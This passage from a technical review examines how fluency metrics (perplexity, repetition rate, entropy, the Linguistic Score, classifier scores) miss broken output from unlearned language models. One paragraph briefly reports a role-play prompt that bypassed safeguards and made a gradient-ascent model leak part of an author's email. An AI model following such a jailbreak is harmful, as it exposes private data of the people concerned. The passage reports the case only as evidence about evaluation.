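| PDU | 58.0% | 663 | 41.3% |
| NPO | 12.8% | 704 | 46.4% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 707 | 45.9% |

GradDiff produces the most gibberish about the forgotten topics, but on AlpacaEval's general instructions it has the highest entropy of the five unlearned models, only 6% below the original model. An evaluation that used only entropy on AlpacaEval would rank it first.

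Testing fluency on questions from the retain set can also miss the damage, even though these questions are closer in subject to the forget set. When Xu and colleagues applied a version of NPO to Gemma 2, GPT-4o graded the model's fluency at 1.85 out of 5 on forget questions and 4.88 on retain questions, where the original model scored 5.00.

Averaging over all prompts also hides degeneration on the forget questions. Suppose a classifier gives a model's answers an average clean probability of 0.05 on TOFU's 400 forget questions and 0.95 on the other 3,600. The average over all 4,000 is 0.86, which looks like a slight decline. If only 40 of the 4,000 were forget questions, the average would be 0.94.

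Small changes to a prompt can switch the damage on or off. After training on a simpler dataset about the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues' RMU model broke down on every capitalised "Challenger" but not on "challenger" in lower case. Xu and colleagues asked a gradient-ascent model how fans could contact an author, and it wrote "at" 128 times. When they put the same question inside a role-play prompt designed to bypass safeguards, the model wrote "at at" and then part of the author's email address. The second answer would get a better repetition rate, even though it leaks private information.

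### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding tends to produce loops, while unrestricted sampling tends to produce word salad. Suppose that after unlearning, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the same token at every step and spreads the rest over thousands of others. Greedy decoding repeats that token, while sampling picks one of the others 70% of the time and produces a string of unrelated tokens. The model is equally broken in both cases, but the loop would get a low perplexity and the word salad a high one.

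Greedy decoding can also hide or exaggerate damage. If a model starts a normal answer with probability 0.6 and a broken one with probability 0.4, greedy decoding always gives the normal answer, so the measured failure rate is 0%. If the probabilities are reversed, the measured rate is 100%. Sampling many answers would give failure rates of about 40% in the first case and 60% in the second.

In Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, greedy decoding ended in repetition far more often than sampling did, but that model had not gone through unlearning. Mekala and colleagues used greedy decoding for their unlearned models, while Xu and colleagues and Cong and colleagues used sampling. Their results therefore don't show how much the same unlearned model's score would change between greedy decoding and sampling.

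The sampling in the last two papers is closer to greedy decoding than it sounds. It combines three settings: a temperature of 0.7, top-k of 5 and top-p of 0.9. A temperature $T$ below 1 makes probable tokens more probable:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Top-k then keeps only the five most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of these whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Suppose the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.8 and four alternatives have 0.05 each. Unrestricted sampling would leave the loop about once in five steps. But at a temperature of 0.7, the repeated token's probability rises to 0.93, so top-p removes all four alternatives and the loop continues. This may be why Xu and colleagues' sampled answers still contain "at" 128 times in a row.

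The number format of the model's weights can also change the result. Xu and colleagues gave a model unlearned by gradient ascent the prompt "Sven Eriksson resides at". In float16, the model repeated "at" until it reached the length limit. In bfloat16, which stores each number less precisely, it gave the street address it was supposed to forget. A single pair of sampled answers could differ by chance, but bfloat16 also lowered the forgetting rate across the whole dataset, from 0.93 to 0.84 for gradient ascent and from 0.88 to 0.72 for NPO. A fluency evaluation should therefore use the same number format as the deployed model.

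### Where the length limit cuts the answer

A length limit hides any damage that starts after it. Peleg and colleagues limit answers to 50 tokens, Xu and colleagues to 128, and Gandikota and colleagues to 500. The next table shows how these limits affect an invented answer that has no repetition for its first 100 tokens and then repeats one word forever. It uses the same token losses as the word loop in the earlier perplexity example.

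| Length limit | Perplexity | Repetition rate (n = 4) | Combined entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 12.2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 128 tokens | 7.8 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| 500 tokens | 1.7 | 0.80 | 2.1 |

At 50 tokens, none of the three measures shows a problem with the answer. At 128 tokens, the loop has started, but only the repetition rate shows it. Entropy has gone up because the text is longer. At 500 tokens, both the repetition rate and entropy show the loop, while perplexity is better than at either shorter length.

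Answer length can change a failure rate just as much. If a model has a 0.5% chance of falling into a permanent loop at each token and never ends an answer early, 22% of its answers are looping by token 50, 47% by token 128 and 92% by token 500.

Evaluators can also check what share of answers reach the length limit, because a model in a loop rarely produces the token that ends an answer. Most answers in the forget set of KnowUnDo, one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, are 10 to 20 words long, so a 128-token answer is worth inspecting even if its fluency score is normal. The check is less useful for open-ended instructions, where a good answer may also be long.

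### What an average hides

A model that ruins 28% of its answers and a model whose answers are all slightly odd can both have a mean cleanness of 0.72. A failure rate distinguishes them. If an evaluation counts every answer below 0.5 as a failure, the first model has a failure rate of 28% and the second has a rate of 0%. The failure rate depends on the threshold, so the evaluation should also report a histogram or a few percentiles.

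A report of a failure rate should also include the sample size. If 56 of 200 answers fail, the rate is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 34%. If none of 200 fail, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is not true when many prompts are rewordings of the same question. Peleg and colleagues use 15 wordings of each question, and 12.8% of the Ministral NPO model's answers are gibberish. The share of questions that produce gibberish for at least one wording would be about 87% if the failures were spread at random, but could be as low as about 13% if they were concentrated in certain questions. Peleg and colleagues already count a fact as forgotten only if no wording reveals it. Applying the same worst-case rule to gibberish would show which case is closer to the truth.

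A single answer can determine the average perplexity of a whole set. If 199 answers have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of two billion, the mean is about ten million. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 22, and the median is 20.

In Xu and colleagues' results, one version of NPO has an average perplexity of at least $10^8$ on TOFU's retain questions, but the sample the paper prints from that model has a perplexity of only 5.14, and GPT-4o graded the model's fluency at 3.80. A few extreme answers may have raised the average. That would explain the contrast, but not the mismatch between such high values and the sampling settings.

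### The Linguistic Score

Xu and colleagues created the Linguistic Score because perplexity alone can make a loop look good. They took two measures of vocabulary from research on the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. For a text with $N$ words, $V$ different words and $V_1$ words that appear only once, Brunet's index and Honoré's statistic are:

$$\text{BI} = N^{V^{-0.165}} \qquad \text{HS} = \frac{100 \log N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

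A lower Brunet's index and a higher Honoré's statistic both mean a richer vocabulary. The score converts these two and perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then takes their harmonic mean:

$$\text{LS} = \text{HM}\big(\sigma(-\log \text{PPL}),\ \sigma(-\log \text{BI}),\ \sigma(\log \text{HS})\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the sigmoid undoes the logarithm, since $\sigma(-\log x) = 1/(1+x)$. The whole formula then simplifies to:

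$$\text{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \text{PPL} + \text{BI} + 1/\text{HS}}$$

Perplexity and Brunet's index can't be below 1, so the score can't exceed 0.6. Honoré's statistic hardly affects the result because it is usually in the hundreds or thousands, which makes $1/\text{HS}$ tiny. Its published formula divides by zero when no word repeats. At least two values printed in the paper match a version that adds 0.1 to the denominator, so the table below uses that version.

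The table applies the score to the five example outputs, counting words and punctuation marks as in the n-gram tables. The perplexities are assumed values, 12 for the two fluent answers and those from the earlier illustrations for the others. The last column shows what the scores would be if all five outputs had a perplexity of 12.

| Output | Assumed perplexity | Brunet's index | Linguistic Score | Score at perplexity 12 |
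|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | 45 | 6.4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Sentence loop | 4.5 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Word salad | 8,100 | 4.6 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| Fluent false answer | 12 | 5.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Short refusal | 12 | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The sentence loop gets the best score. Brunet's index varies too little in texts this short to affect the score much, so the score depends mostly on perplexity.

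The index helps when loops are long. One word repeated 128 times has a Brunet's index of 128, which lowers the score to about 0.02 even though the perplexity is close to 1. But a looped sentence of 16 different tokens has an index of only 22 at the same length. With the token losses used for the sentence loop, its perplexity is about 1.5 and its score is 0.12, slightly above the original TOFU model's 0.11 on forget questions.

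Xu and colleagues' results include both successes and failures.

| Test | Model | Perplexity | Linguistic Score | GPT-4o fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo forget questions, Llama 2 | Original | 8.60 | 0.15 | 4.90 |
| | Gradient ascent with retain training | 1.33 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| | ReLearn | 14.47 | 0.12 | 4.94 |
| KnowUnDo retain questions, Gemma 2 | Original | 8.02 | 0.16 | 5.00 |
| | NPO held close to the original | Over $10^{13}$ | 0.00 | 4.88 |

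On Llama 2, the gradient ascent model has the lowest perplexity of the three models, which wrongly suggests that it is the most fluent. The Linguistic Score corrects this by placing it far below the others. On Gemma 2, the NPO model gets the lowest possible Linguistic Score even though GPT-4o rates its writing as nearly perfect.

The order of the calculations probably contributes to this failure. The published values suggest that Xu and colleagues average perplexity over all the answers before computing a single Linguistic Score, so one extreme answer can push the score to zero. Scoring each answer separately and then averaging the scores would limit that answer's effect. If 199 answers scored 0.10 and one scored 0, the average would still be about 0.10.

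On the forget questions, the score also failed to flag the broken gradient-ascent version of Gemma 2 that GPT-4o had graded close to 1. The model's score and perplexity imply a Brunet's index of about 8, which is typical of normal answers, so its output can't have been mainly one word repeated up to the length limit. Neither part of the score detected whatever was wrong with the output.

*Decouple to Forget*, by Cong and colleagues, later used the Linguistic Score, but some of its reported values are impossible under the published formula. The table shows the paper's results for TOFU's retain questions. Guard and SU are unlearning methods that assign unequal weights to examples or tokens.

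| Model | Perplexity | Linguistic Score | GPT-4o fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.40 | 0.10 | 4.99 |
| Guard | 15,000 | 0.72 | 4.14 |
| SU | 31,000 | 0.70 | 4.50 |
| The paper's own method | 6.96 | 0.73 | 4.76 |

The original model's score of 0.10 fits the formula, but the other three scores are above the formula's maximum of 0.6, so they must come from a different calculation or scale. The table therefore doesn't show that the paper's method produces text seven times as good as the original model's, and GPT-4o graded the original model's text higher.

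### Fluency inside OpenUnlearning's ranking

Dorna and colleagues also combine fluency with other measurements. For their comparison of eight unlearning methods on TOFU, they calculate a utility score from model utility and forget fluency, which is a gibberish classifier's score for answers to forget prompts. They divide each by the original model's value and take the harmonic mean:

$$U = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{MU}} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

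The fluency score covers forget prompts, which model utility does not. It also counts as much as the nine scores within model utility combined.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of utility, memorization and privacy. The memorization score is higher when the model reproduces less of the forgotten data, and the privacy score is higher when an attacker's tests give similar results for the unlearned model and the retain model. Dorna and colleagues also report a ranking that leaves out privacy.

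| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
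| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When privacy is removed, GradDiff moves from last place to first, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need a reference model, falls from first to sixth. Dorna and colleagues attribute GradDiff's rise to excessive forgetting, which counts as success in the memorization score.

The paper doesn't report fluency separately, but the formula gives a minimum for it. If neither part of utility can exceed 1, GradDiff's 0.79 means that its fluency is at least 0.65 of the original model's. It would be exactly 0.65 if model utility were undamaged, and higher if model utility also fell. For RMU, the minimum is 0.44. The score therefore doesn't show whether, after RMU, the model writes badly about the forgotten authors or has lost knowledge about everything else.

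Neither overall score responds much to poor writing by GradDiff. With privacy included, its score stays at about 0.009 even if its utility rises to a perfect 1.00, because its privacy score is very low. Without privacy, GradDiff would keep first place even with intact model utility and fluency at only 0.46 of the original's. A separate minimum for fluency would prevent a method from offsetting broken answers with thorough forgetting.

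NPO's utility of 0.99 implies that its fluency was at least 98% of the original model's. This is surprising because Mekala and colleagues measured a Text Cleanness of only 0.72 for NPO on Llama 2 and 0.41 on Llama 3.2 3B. Dorna and colleagues used a different base model, the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, but the difference in tuning may matter more. Mekala and colleagues did not consider the text generated for forget prompts when tuning. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memorization and utility, so fluency on forget prompts influenced their choice.

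The paper states that each method received 27 tuning trials, but the settings it lists give 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the others. Using the same classifier to pick the best of many trials and to compute the final score can also favour settings that happen to suit that classifier. Having a judge or human readers check the outputs would show whether the selected models write well.

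### What a test of fluency metrics would need

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve unlearning metrics for faithfulness and robustness. They left out fluency, but fluency metrics could be tested the same way.

The faithfulness test used 30 models trained with the forget set's facts and 30 trained without them. Faithfulness is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the metric than one without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The Truth Ratio had the highest faithfulness, at 0.95, and ROUGE had 0.79.

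Robustness was tested by modifying roughly 400 unlearned models in two ways. One was to reduce the precision of the weights to 4 bits, which should not bring forgotten knowledge back. The other was to retrain models on the forget set and check whether the knowledge returned faster than a retain model could learn it. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer's beginning a model needs to complete the rest, was the best metric overall, at 0.85.

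The same approach could work for fluency, but it would need different models. The 60 models differ in what they know, and most of them probably write normally because all went through ordinary training. A fluency metric should therefore have an AUC of about 0.5 on them. A much higher or lower value would suggest that the metric responds to the subject matter or style of the answers.

A faithfulness test for a fluency metric would compare its scores on answers that human readers have labeled broken or intact. The intact group should include short refusals and fluent false answers. The two groups should have similar lengths, because otherwise a metric could score well just by measuring length.

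Each type of damage also needs its own AUC. Suppose a perplexity-based metric ranks every word salad below every intact answer, but every loop above them. Its AUC is 1 for word salad and 0 for loops. The pooled AUC would be 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of both and 0.8 on one with 80% word salad, even though the metric is always wrong about loops.

Researchers could test a metric's robustness by scoring the same models with different length limits, decoding methods and prompt wordings. If the metric ranks two models differently at 50 and 500 tokens, they should report both results. They could also damage a growing share of each answer and check that the score falls steadily.

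Dorna and colleagues' robustness test excludes models that lose more than 20% of their model utility, because nobody would use them in practice. A fluency test would have to keep these models as clear examples of widespread damage. It would also need models that break down only on forget prompts, and these models can already pass the filter. The paper's more than 450 published models could supply many of the answers, but people would still have to label those answers.
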